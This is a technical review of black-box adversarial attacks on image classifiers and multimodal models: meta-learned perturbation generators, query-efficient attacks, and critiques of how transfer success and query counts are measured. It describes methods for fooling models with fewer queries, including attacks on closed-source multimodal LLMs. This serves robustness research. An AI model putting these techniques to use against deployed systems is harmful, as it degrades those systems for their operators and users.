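Yin and colleagues improved the surrogate gradient with the skip gradient method, which changes how much of the gradient passes through a network's skip connections, the shortcuts around its layers. Using it when training and adapting the generator raised first-query success by 4.9 to 14.2 points across the four targets, more than adaptation and surrogate fitting together had added on any of them.

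### The cost on the surrogate itself

Learning from many images makes the generator worse than PGD at attacking the model it was trained on. When the same ResNet-50 was both surrogate and target, PGD with 100 steps succeeded on 100% of images and the generator on 74%. When the target was ResNet-18, PGD succeeded on 35.5% and the generator on 56.8%. The generator was used without adaptation or queries in this comparison.

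Yin and colleagues argue that PGD overfits to the surrogate because it follows the surrogate's exact gradient, while the generator learns what successful perturbations for many images have in common. The generator can't reproduce every detail of that gradient, which lowers its score on the surrogate by 26 points but may help it on other models. Ten-step attacks on ResNet-50 likewise transferred worse than one-step attacks.

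However, PGD is a weak transfer attack. Yin and colleagues also tested three stronger ones and pretrained a separate generator on each attack's perturbations. The rates below are averages over the same four ImageNet targets, without adaptation.

| Attack on the surrogate | Success of the attack itself | Success of a generator pretrained on it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.4% | 50.7% |
| Momentum | 52.8% | 61.7% |
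| Momentum with smoothed gradients | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| Input diversity | 37.4% | 66.3% |

The momentum attack alone did slightly better than the generator pretrained on PGD. With smoothed gradients, the generator added only 1.2 points on average and did worse against VGG-16 and WRN-50. The generator's large gain over PGD is therefore partly because PGD is a weak attack. Still, the generator pretrained on input-diversity perturbations did better than any of the four attacks alone.

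### Starting a query attack from the generator

Yin and colleagues combined MCG with six query attacks. The Square attack is a good test because it is already efficient without MCG. Its success rate was at least 99% in every test below except those on adversarially trained targets. The table gives the mean number of queries, averaged over four targets in most rows and two in the last. The attacks are untargeted unless marked otherwise.

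| Test | Square alone | Square with MCG | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 249 | 44 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 589 | 106 | 82% |
| ImageNet | 126 | 60 | 52% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 1,420 | 1,047 | 26% |
| Generator from CIFAR-10, targets from CIFAR-100 | 154 | 75 | 51% |
| Generator from ImageNet, targets from OpenImage | 219 | 157 | 28% |
| Generator from five ImageNet classes, targets from five others | 350 | 297 | 15% |
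| Adversarially trained ImageNet targets | 906 | 795 | 12% |

The saving shrinks when the target's classes differ from the surrogate's. In the CIFAR-100 test, the generator and surrogate were trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the targets classified images into a hundred others. The generator still cut the mean by half, and its first perturbation fooled each target on more than half of the images. When Yin and colleagues split ten ImageNet classes between surrogate and target, the saving was only 15%. The ordinary ImageNet test was probably easier because the generator had been trained on images of the same ten classes it was tested on.

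The success rates on the adversarially trained targets were 92.4% and 91.4%, with or without MCG. The generator had learned from an ordinary ResNet-50, and Yin and colleagues attribute the small reduction in queries to the different decision boundaries of robust models. With SignHunter, the generator caused mild negative transfer on one of these targets, lowering the success rate from 88.2% to 86.5% and raising the mean number of queries from 931 to 1,058.

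MCG is more useful against a target that adds random noise to each query, a defence that Feng and colleagues had suggested but not tested. Against an undefended WRN-50, the Square attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 136 queries. The noise lowered its success rate to 88.9% and raised the mean to 1,488. Starting from MCG raised success to 90.7% and lowered the mean to 307, since noise can't disrupt a search that ends on the first query. The defence also lowered CG-Attack's success rate from 89.6% to 79.8%. MCG didn't change that rate but reduced the mean from 541 to 332 queries.

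Generators that aren't flows also reduce the number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack averaged 249 queries with no generator, 72 with an ordinary convolutional generator, 63 with a recurrent one, and 44 with the flow c-Glow.

Some of the figures for MCG with CG-Attack are less reliable. For untargeted attacks on the same four CIFAR-10 targets, one comparison gives mean query counts of 74 to 263 and another gives 13 to 42. Only the second comparison includes TREMBA and AdvFlow, so the size of MCG's advantage over them on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

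### Other definitions of a task

Yin and colleagues name MetaAttack as the only earlier attempt to use example-level transferability in a black-box attack of this kind. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced MetaAttack in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*. It trains a network to predict the loss gradient from an image. Each training task consists of one source classifier and its gradients at a set of images. However, all tasks share the same images, so the meta-learning algorithm, Reptile, mainly prepares the network for a new classifier rather than a new image.

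The network then adapts during the attack on each image. On CIFAR-10, the attack estimates 500 of the 3,072 gradient values in every fifth iteration, querying the target twice for each, and retrains the network on those estimates. In the other four iterations, it uses the network's predictions instead of estimating gradients with queries. Against a ResNet-34 on a reduced version of ImageNet, the predicted gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.356 with the true ones, and the untargeted attack needed 3,268 queries. ZOO, which estimates gradients only by querying, reached a similarity of 0.395 but needed 25,344 queries.

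Adaptation matters more in MetaAttack than in MCG because each round of it can use up to 1,000 queries. Even with random initial weights, the network succeeded on 91.2% of handwritten digits, with a mean of 1,721 queries. The meta-trained network succeeded on all of them with a mean of 1,103. A network trained on a single classifier without Reptile also succeeded on all of them, but needed a mean of 1,899 queries. It differed from the meta-trained network in both the number of classifiers and the training method, so it is again unclear how much Reptile contributed.

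*Back in Black* reports that MetaAttack greatly reduces the number of queries needed for targeted attacks. On the reduced ImageNet, it also succeeded less often. Against VGG-19, MetaAttack averaged 11,498 queries and succeeded on 54% of images, while AutoZoom, another query attack, averaged 53,778 queries and succeeded on 87%.

*Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) defines a task as the sequence of queries from an attack on one image and one network. Its surrogate, the Simulator, learns to imitate an unfamiliar network from the first part of the sequence and predict the network's scores for the rest. Both the image and the network can change between tasks, so training covers transfer across both images and networks.

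The first $t$ iterations of the attack query the target. After that, only every $m$-th iteration does, and the Simulator answers the others. With two queries per iteration, $t=10$ and $m=5$, an attack of 100 iterations would take 56 queries instead of 200. The attacker also retrains the Simulator each time the target returns new answers, which Ma and colleagues found crucial in difficult attacks. They claim to need several orders of magnitude fewer queries than their baseline, but if the number of iterations stays the same, the schedule alone can reduce queries by at most a factor of $m$.

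A different group of methods uses no answers from the target at all. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, work on one image and form each task from a random selection of known models. Several models play the part of surrogates, and the attack first takes a few gradient steps on them. It then takes one step on the remaining model, which plays the target, and adds only that last step to the perturbation. To first order, the last step increases

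$$J_{\text{target}}(x)+\alpha\,\nabla J_{\text{surrogates}}(x)\cdot\nabla J_{\text{target}}(x),$$

where $J_{\text{target}}$ is the loss of the model that plays the target. The second term favours perturbed images at which the models' gradients agree. It resembles the extra term in Reptile, except that the variable is the image and not a network's weights.

In targeted ImageNet attacks with input diversity, this procedure raised the average success rate on five unseen models from 19.4% to 47.9%. It took about three times as long as the baseline in the untargeted tests, but Yuan and colleagues report that it still beat the baseline when they used fewer tasks to make the running times nearly equal. They describe the method as only inspired by meta-learning, because it trains no network.

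Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) vary both the data and the model in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (LLTA). They resize and pad the image at random and alter how gradients pass backwards through the surrogate, leaving its predictions unchanged. Each task combines one altered image with one altered surrogate. They report a success rate 12.85% higher than that of earlier transfer attacks.

Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, train the surrogate itself so that perturbations made on it fool other known models. This requires differentiating through the attack, so they designed a differentiable one. They report much higher success than existing methods, including against adversarially trained targets.

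| Method | One task | What it learns | Uses the target's answers to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | The attack on one image | A perturbation generator | The surrogate, then the generator through it |
| MetaAttack | One classifier and its gradients | A gradient predictor | The predictor |
| Simulator Attack | One query sequence | A surrogate | The surrogate |
| Meta Gradient | A random set of models | One perturbation | Nothing |
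| LLTA | An altered image and an altered surrogate | One perturbation | Nothing |
| Meta-Surrogate Model | No explicit tasks | A surrogate | Nothing |

An attacker can also update a surrogate without meta-learning, as LeBA and hybrid batch attacks do. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) examines which queries are most useful for training a surrogate. It uses a targeted PGD attack on a robust ResNet-18 to blend an image gradually into another class, for example an aircraft carrier into a trailer truck. The blended images look natural and lie close to the target's decision boundaries, so the target's labels for them show where those boundaries are. In the paper's tests, a surrogate trained on these labels produced better attacks.

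Researchers were still adapting these ideas in 2026. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* groups MCG with CG-Attack and DifAttack. All three learn something beforehand and then adjust it by querying the target. DifAttack trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, on pairs of benign and adversarial images. The autoencoder separates the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine how it looks. During the attack, DifAttack changes only the adversarial features.

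*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attacks on models that keep adjusting to the inputs they receive. Its method learns perturbations on a local surrogate over many randomly constructed tasks, so that they work alongside data the attacker doesn't control. A second loss limits changes to the model's outputs on benign inputs in the same batch.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) applies Reptile to the perturbation. Each task is to find a universal perturbation for one attack target. The inner update adapts a shared starting perturbation to each target using a few images, and the outer update moves the starting perturbation towards the average of the adapted perturbations.

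## How to count successes and queries

An attack's reported success rate depends partly on how researchers count successes. In 2026, two groups tested the same attack, P2FA, on image classifiers of the Swin family. Both made the perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 steps on the 255-step scale. Wang and colleagues reported success on 83.2% of images, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reported 33.4%. The two groups differed in which images they counted, among other things.

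### Errors that existed before the attack

Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the target's prediction is wrong. Their glossary defines a benign sample as one the network classifies correctly, but their formula doesn't exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained target in their benchmark, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The table shows three attacks made on ResNet-50.

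| Attack | Success on VGG-16 | Success on the adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 54.6% | 40.0% |
| Ten small steps (I-FGSM) | 36.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten small steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 40.6% |

The attacks differ by up to 21 points on VGG-16 and by less than one point on the robust target. Suppose that the target misclassifies a share $e$ of the images before the attack. Let $s$ be the share of the remaining images that the attack fools, and $r$ the share of the old errors that the perturbation happens to correct. The reported rate is then

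$$(1-e)\,s+e\,(1-r).$$

An attack that changes no predictions scores $e$. Wang and colleagues don't publish $e$ for this target, but the lowest score of any untargeted attack on it was 38.4%. If perturbations never correct errors, $e$ can't be higher than that. Many different attacks score around 40%, which suggests that $e$ isn't much lower. The next table gives $s$ for three possible values of $e$, with $r=0$.

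| Error before the attack | Share of I-FGSM's score that is old errors | New errors, I-FGSM | New errors, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| 35% | 88% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 38% | 96% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

If the error before the attack was 38%, MI-FGSM fooled about 1.5 times as many images as I-FGSM, a difference that is barely visible in the published column.

Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem because a misclassified image rarely lands in the attacker's chosen class by chance. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, OPS scored 45.2%, while every other attack scored between 0% and 0.3% on the same target.

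Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a clean-correct subset of 500 images, but they don't seem to have applied it fully in their tests of purifiers. A purifier alters an image before classification to remove any perturbation, for example by blurring, compression or a diffusion model. All eight purifiers passed their output to the same ResNet-50. On unperturbed images, the ResNet-50 was right 100% of the time alone, 87.0% behind a blurring filter and 89.4% behind JPEG compression. Neither blurring nor JPEG compression is random, so the researchers must have selected the images using only the undefended classifier.

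This inflates the scores of weak attacks the most. The published average for ordinary PGD perturbations is 25.7%, which includes the undefended classifier at 100%. Averaging over only the eight purifiers gives 16.5%, and removing the old errors, again with $r=0$, lowers this to about 10%. For the group's own attack, the same two steps lower the published average from 80.4% to 79.5% and then to about 78%.

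Filtering to images that every compared model classifies correctly tends to leave easy ones, and the set shrinks as researchers add models. Ten models with 20% error each would leave 80% of the images if they all failed on the same ones, but only 11% if their errors were independent. It therefore helps to publish each model's pre-attack error alongside the filtered result.

### Which models belong in the average

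Wang and colleagues rank attacks by their average success on 13 models. One of the 13 is ResNet-50, the surrogate for most of the attacks, so for those attacks the ResNet-50 column measures success with full access, not transfer. The last column below excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
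| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| Skip gradient method | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| Meta-Surrogate Model | 47.0% | 45.2% |

The single step transfers better than I-FGSM by seven points, rather than by fewer than three. The published average puts the Meta-Surrogate Model of Qin and colleagues at a disadvantage, because its perturbations come from a surrogate of its own and have to transfer to ResNet-50. They succeed there on 68.7% of images, while the skip gradient method gets 100% because ResNet-50 is its surrogate. Without the ResNet-50 column, the Meta-Surrogate Model's lead grows from half a point to about three. That is still modest, given that Qin and colleagues reported much higher success than existing attacks.

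The effect is larger for attacks on several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues' basic ensemble attack uses four networks as surrogates. It averages 66.8% when those four are included and 52.2% on the other nine models alone.

### Budgets and goals

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that untargeted tests at 16 steps overestimate transfer, because a perturbation of that size may damage the picture enough to confuse many models that have no weakness in common. Their main test is therefore untargeted at 4 steps. They add a targeted test at 16 steps and a test between an ordinary and a robust model with the same architecture. The table gives average success on three ordinary classifiers for perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50.

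| Attack | Untargeted, 16 steps | Untargeted, 4 steps | Targeted, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The smaller budget lowers every rate and reduces most of the differences. At 4 steps, every attack still fooled ResNet-50 itself on at least 94.2% of the images, so the drop in the middle column comes from weaker transfer rather than a failure to find perturbations.

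The rates at 16 steps need not have come from damage to the picture. PGD had the same budget and fooled the other classifiers on only 6.2% of images. It would have done much better if perturbations of that size were enough to confuse any model. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the gradients are weakly aligned, so a perturbation in a useful direction can fall short of the target's boundary when the budget is cut to a quarter. A direct test of the damage hypothesis would add random noise, or perturbations made for other images, at the full 16 steps.

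The targeted column is also hard to interpret. AWT reached the chosen class on only 13.6% of images on ResNet-50 itself, and BFA on 27.0%, so they had few successes to transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for these attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues use 300 for targeted attacks. With 300 steps and the same budget, L2T, an attack that learns how best to transform the image at each step, reached the chosen class on 41.5% of images for a vision transformer and 84.3% for a Swin. Targeted transfer is evidently possible at this budget, though perhaps not with the attacks and settings in the table.

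The test with matching architectures is more convincing. At 4 steps, perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust one on 0.4% to 2.2% of images, depending on the attack. Perturbations from the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 1.4% to 6.4%. PGD with full access fooled the robust network on 32.2% and the ordinary one on 100%. Sharing an architecture does little for transfer when two models are trained this differently.

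The budget can reverse a conclusion about surrogates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5, a system that answers questions about pictures, and changed only its image encoder. They made perturbations on three adversarially trained encoders and tested them with the ordinary CLIP encoder.

| Budget | Robust encoders to ordinary CLIP | Direct attack on ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.8–2.4% | 35.0% |
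| 16 steps | 28.2–31.0% | 39.6% |

At 4 steps the robust surrogates were almost useless, but at 16 they did nearly as well as direct access. This may help explain why *RobustBlack* and Awad et al., which used these two budgets, disagreed about robust surrogates.

No single budget can settle such questions. At a budget of 16 steps, the group's attack succeeded on 100% of images against all eight purifiers, so that test couldn't rank them. At 4 steps, the success rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%. A curve of success against $\varepsilon$ would show both results, as well as the error before the attack at $\varepsilon=0$.

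Equal $\varepsilon$ also doesn't guarantee that two perturbations are equally visible. DiffBreak, a competing attack on purifiers, limits LPIPS instead, an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Wang, Zheng and colleagues set DiffBreak's limit to the LPIPS distance that their own perturbations had reached. This is fairer than comparing unmatched limits, although it means one method's results determine the other's limit.

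### Transfer within families of defences

The main claim of Wang, Zheng and colleagues is that defences built to be robust in similar ways share weaknesses, so that breaking one may expose the rest. They tested this with PGD or a simple extension of it, because success with a method not designed for transfer would point to the models and not to the attack. They also report a normalised rate, which adjusts for targets that are hard to fool even with full access:

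$$\text{normalised rate}=\frac{\text{success of perturbations made on another model}}{\text{success of the same attack made directly on the target}}.$$

The ranges below are for untargeted attacks at 4 steps.

| Family | Direct success | Success after transfer | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifiers | 14.2–42.0% | 1.4–13.6% | 10–32% |
| Adversarially trained image encoders | 12.8–13.8% | 6.0–11.8% | 43–91% |
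| Purifiers | – | 58.0–96.2% | – |

For the classifiers, the average success rate after transfer is 5.8%, about twice the 2.8% that PGD achieved between ordinary classifiers but still too low to count as breaking the whole family. The normalised average is higher, at 18%, because the direct attacks were also weak. The plain rate matters more to an attacker, while the normalised rate is better for judging whether two models have the same weaknesses.

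The normalised rate is flawed because its denominator changes with the attack. OPS had almost the same average success after transfer as PGD, 5.9%, but its normalised average is 48%, which is higher only because OPS was worse at attacking these classifiers directly. The ratio can also exceed 100%. At 16 steps, perturbations made on one robust encoder, TeCoA, succeeded on 34.8% of questions with another, SimCLIP, while the direct attack on SimCLIP succeeded on 33.2%. Dividing every attack's rate by the success of one strong direct attack would keep the denominator the same across attacks and make ratios above 100% less likely.

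To look for the cause, Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixel values would raise the loss, lower it or hardly affect it. Maps from robust classifiers resembled each other even across architectures, but they had almost nothing in common with maps from ordinary classifiers. This agrees with the gradient comparisons in *RobustBlack*.

The purifiers provide the most dramatic evidence, but the attacker in that test knew the ResNet-50 behind all of them. The researchers made perturbations through DDIM, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, and the same ResNet-50, then changed only the purifier. They reply that sharing a classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, since perturbations made through a blurring filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure, a stronger diffusion purifier, on only 7.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for those made through DDIM. The choice of surrogate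 purifier therefore matters a great deal, but the shared classifier may still be necessary for rates this high. A test with a different classifier behind each purifier would show whether it is.

### Failed attacks and the cost of a success

When researchers average queries over successes only, as Yin and colleagues do, an attack can look efficient because it fails on every difficult image. An attack that fooled a tenth of the images, using 20 queries each time, would have a mean and a median of 20. If each failure counted as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the mean would be 9,002.

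Yin and colleagues' results for the noise-defended WideResNet-50 show how much this can matter.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 88.9% | 1,488 | 2,433 |
| CG-Attack | 79.8% | 541 | 2,452 |
| Square with MCG | 90.7% | 307 | 1,208 |
| CG-Attack with MCG | 79.8% | 332 | 2,285 |

Counting only successes makes CG-Attack appear almost three times as efficient as Square, but the two are equally efficient when failures are included. Even with MCG, most of CG-Attack's queries go to the fifth of the images on which it never fooled the model.

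Counting failures at the full budget has a weakness of its own, because the result depends on a limit that the experimenter chose. With a limit of 1,000 queries, failures would cost a tenth as much, and some slow successes would become failures. A curve avoids this. Let $S(q)$ be the share of all attacked inputs that the attack has fooled after $q$ queries. For a limit of $B$ queries, the mean with failures counted as $B$ is the area above the curve:

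$$\sum_{q=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-S(q)\bigr).$$

Suppose an attack is run on five inputs with a limit of 1,000 queries each. It succeeds on four of them, after 1, 1, 20 and 300 queries, and fails on the fifth. The mean is 80.5 queries over the successes and 264.4 over all five inputs, counting the failure as 1,000. The curve of success rate against queries reaches 40% after the first query, 60% after the 20th and 80% after the 300th. Readers can use this curve to calculate the mean for any smaller limit. The median over all inputs is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 50%, which is 20 here. An attack that fools fewer than half of the inputs has no median.

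Yin and colleagues plot success rate against number of queries for CIFAR-10. MCG raised the success rate of every attack they combined it with at every number of queries, with the largest gains at small numbers. These curves are stronger evidence than the median query counts of 1 in their tables, because they also cover the images on which the first guess failed.

A target that adds random noise may misclassify an image once by chance, and an attack that stops at the first wrong answer will record that as a success. Submitting the final image several more times would show how often the error recurs. These extra queries belong in a separate count because they are part of the evaluation, not the search.

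### What happens before the first query

A query count leaves out all the computation an attacker does on their own models. If Yin and colleagues pretrained MCG on one 50-step PGD perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that alone took 2.5 million gradient computations on the surrogate, before any meta-training, and the median of one query includes none of this work. The omission may not matter to an attacker with plenty of computing power, but it matters in a comparison with Square, which needs no training.

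MCG also uses the target's answers from earlier attacks, and those answers did cost queries. If the attacker wanted to fool the earlier images anyway, the extra cost is zero. If the attacker collected the answers only to prepare for later attacks, the cost has to be shared out. With $Q$ preparatory queries, $N$ later inputs and an average of $\bar q$ queries on each, the cost per input is

$$\bar q+\frac{Q}{N}.$$

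If 5,000 preparatory queries save 50 queries on each later input, they reduce the total only when the attacker has more than 100 inputs. An attacker with ten inputs would make fewer queries without them. A paper should therefore report the computation and data used on surrogates, the target queries made in advance, and the queries made for each input.

The time needed to compute a perturbation can vary greatly, even for attacks that never query the target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged each gradient over five runs to deal with randomness in the purifier, and the attack took 2.3 minutes per image. With ten runs, it took 21.4 minutes because the runs no longer fitted into memory together. Success against the undefended classifier rose only from 87.6% to 89.2%. Because time depends on hardware limits such as memory, the number of gradient computations is worth reporting too.

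### New attacks that lose to old ones

Wang and colleagues reran over a hundred published transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images and found that many newer ones did no better than older ones. Their reference for attacks that change how the gradient is calculated is VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each step using gradients at nearby points. Its success rate averaged 52.7%, and ten of the 21 such attacks listed after it scored lower. For attacks that transform the input, the reference is DEM, which extends input diversity with several resizing factors. It averaged 68.1%, and seven of the 15 such attacks listed after it scored lower.

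They blame unfair comparisons, because papers proposing new attacks had left out relevant baselines. Some had compared input transformations with attacks that only change the gradient calculation, which are usually weaker. A new method can also beat the attack it modifies and still be uncompetitive. I-FGS²M, which varies the size of each pixel's step, raised I-FGSM's average success rate from 27.7% to 31.4%, still far below VMI-FGSM's.

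But VMI-FGSM computes several gradients for each one I-FGSM computes, so this comparison isn't entirely fair either. A method that needs few gradients may be the best choice for an attacker limited to ten per image. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, and the natural next step would be to rank attacks given equal computation. Comparisons of query attacks need the same care, because an untuned baseline, like the one that Lord and colleagues sped up, can make almost any new attack look good.

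Wang and colleagues also advise saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, since many papers test unrounded values that these formats can't store. Rounding moves a pixel value by up to half a step, which is an eighth of a 4-step budget but only a thirty-second of a 16-step one, so it matters more under the stricter protocol. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression can weaken the perturbation. In the purifier tests, strong JPEG compression cut PGD's success under the 4-step budget from 100% to 19.4%. Authors who use JPG should at least state the compression quality.

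### Where the protocols conflict

The two groups agree that evaluation needs common rules, but they recommend or use different ones.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues | Wang, Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted | All 1,000 | 500 that every compared system should classify correctly |
| Main untargeted budget | 16 steps | 4 steps |
| Iterations in targeted attacks | 300 | 10 for classifiers |
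| Surrogate in the average | Included | Excluded |
| Attacks on several surrogates | Included, in their own category | Excluded |
| Comparison between types of attack | Discouraged | Used |

These choices don't fully explain the gap between P2FA's success rates of 83.2% and 33.4%. Both rates are for one target and the same budget, so image selection is the only choice in the table that could contribute to the gap. Both groups describe their images as the ImageNet-compatible set. Even if P2FA had fooled the Swin on all 500 images that the stricter protocol dropped, as well as on 33.4% of the 500 it kept, its rate over all 1,000 would be 66.7%, more than 16 points below 83.2%.

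The rest of the gap must come from details readers seldom notice. The step size was a tenth of the budget in one study and a quarter in the other. The two Swin networks may also have differed in size or training. Wang and colleagues warn that one popular software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, and they recommend using the new weights. Two papers can therefore test different models under the same architecture name, which is a good reason to specify the exact weights of both surrogate and target.

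The advice to compare attacks only within a category suits researchers testing whether a new input transformation improves on earlier ones, but not those testing combination-based attacks such as CG-Attack and MCG. These attacks are meant to improve on pure transfer and pure querying, so researchers have to compare all three kinds on the same images and targets. They can report a transfer attack's success rate at one query and plot the other attacks' success rates against the number of queries.

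## How to separate differences between inputs from differences between models

A success rate is an average over inputs and models, so very different results can have the same rate. Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate model to make one perturbation for each of four inputs, then tries each perturbed input on four target models, A to D. The three tables below show invented results, with a 1 wherever the target makes an error. The success rate in each table is 50%.

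Here two inputs fool every model:

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here every input fools the same two models:

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

And here each input fools a different pair of models:

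| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If only the input matters, an attacker benefits from choosing the image, and a trial on any one model predicts the result on the others. A defender gains nothing by replacing model A with model B. Running all four models and looking for disagreement may not help either, because they make mistakes on the same inputs.

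If only the model matters, the attacker can learn whether the target is vulnerable from one trial with any image, and the defender should switch to model C or D.

If each input fools a different pair of models, every model is vulnerable to something, so switching models only changes which inputs work. But two models are still correct on each input, so a defender who runs all four will see them disagree. An attacker who tries two random inputs on one model has a 5 in 6 chance that at least one works. If only the model matters, a second input leaves the chance at 1 in 2.

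### Splitting the variation

Let $s_{ij}$ be the result for input $i$ on model $j$, $r_i$ the success rate of input $i$ over all $k$ models, $c_j$ the success rate on model $j$ over all $n$ inputs, and $m$ the overall rate. The variance of the results then splits into three parts:

$$m(1-m)=\frac1n\sum_i(r_i-m)^2+\frac1k\sum_j(c_j-m)^2+\frac1{nk}\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-r_i-c_j+m)^2 .$$

The terms on the right are the input part, the model part and the interaction, which is the variance left after accounting for the separate averages for inputs and models. Each table above has a variance of 0.25, all of which is in one of these three parts.

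Real results are usually mixed. Suppose that input 1 fools all four models, input 2 fools A, B and C, input 3 fools only A, and input 4 fools none. The success rate is still 50%, but 62.5% of the variance lies between inputs, 12.5% between models and 25% in the interaction.

With few models, chance can look like a difference between inputs. If coin flips decided every result for 1,000 inputs and four models, the formula would still attribute about 25% of the variance to the inputs, because each input's rate comes from only four trials. The interaction also includes randomness in the attack, such as a random starting point. Researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from this randomness by making several perturbations for each input.

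The surrogate can vary too, so *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) gives each model two scores. "Transmissibility" measures how well perturbations made on the model fool other models, and "receivability" measures how easily perturbations made on other models fool it. Each score is the Euclidean norm of a list of transfer rates, so, like an average, it can hide differences between them. For example, rates of 50%, 50% and 50% have about the same norm (0.87) as rates of 87%, 0% and 0%, whose mean is only 29%.

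### A hundred copies of the same network

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, ran experiments large enough to estimate such a split. They trained 101 copies of a convolutional network on handwritten digits, changing only the random initial weights. One copy was the surrogate and the other 100 were targets. For each of 1,000 images, they made 100 perturbations with a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the surrogate's decision boundary. They also tested the digit perturbations on 100 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees). A separate experiment used 101 copies of VGG-19 and 100 CIFAR-10 images.

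For each perturbation, they recorded the share of targets it fooled. On the digit networks, the mean share was 0.08. The shares had a standard deviation of 0.18 over all perturbations, but only 0.02 on average among perturbations for the same image. The total variance of the individual results is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074. Of this, 0.18² = 0.032 lies between perturbations, and only about 0.0004 lies between perturbations for the same image. The same calculation for all three groups of targets gives these approximate shares of the variance:

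| Targets | Mean success | Source image | Perturbation, same image | Target and interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit networks | 8% | 43% | 1% | 56% |
| Random forests | 74% | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| VGG-19 copies | 36% | 72% | 16% | 12% |

The shares for perturbations of the same image are probably a little too low, because squaring an average standard deviation understates the average variance. Even so, the VGG-19 results clearly resemble the table in which only the input matters, since most perturbations fooled either nearly all the copies or nearly none.

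Katzir and Elovici warn that a different choice of test images could produce a very different transfer rate for the same two models. This warning is better supported than their claim that the transferability of each example is independent of all the others. That claim is too strong, since perturbations for the same digit had very similar success rates.

The small share for targets doesn't extend to targets in general, because the copies differed only in their initial weights. The pattern changed a great deal across model families, and the correlation between a perturbation's success on the digit networks and on the random forests was only 0.24.

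### Crossing seen and unseen inputs with seen and unseen models

An attack that learns beforehand, such as a trained generator, needs a test that changes its inputs and models separately as well as together. An input is "seen" if the attacker used it in training, and a model is "seen" if the attacker used its gradients or scores. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| | Seen inputs | Unseen inputs |
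|---|---|---|
| Seen models | 95% | 85% |
| Unseen models | 70% | 45% |

New inputs lower the rate by 10 points on seen models and by 25 on unseen ones. With both new inputs and new models, the rate is 45%, which is 15 points below the 60% expected if the separate losses added up. An experimenter who tested only seen models on seen inputs and unseen models on unseen inputs would find a drop of 50 points but couldn't tell how much of it came from the inputs, the models, or the combination.

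Both rows of the table should use the same inputs, and both columns should use the same models. Otherwise, results might differ only because the unseen images are easier. The inputs should also be ones that the models classify correctly without a perturbation.

Published tests of the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) include only part of this design. Without adaptation, the generator's success rate was 74% on its own surrogate and averaged 51% on the four unseen ImageNet targets. Moving to a new model therefore lowered the success rate by about 23 percentage points on average, although the set of attacked images may have differed between models. Yin and colleagues report no success rates for training images, so the effect of moving to new inputs is unknown.

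Feng and colleagues used three of their four networks as surrogates for the fourth. This kept the target unseen, but the surrogates could still include a network with a similar architecture. ResNet and PyramidNet, for example, are both residual networks, and each was a surrogate when the other was the target.

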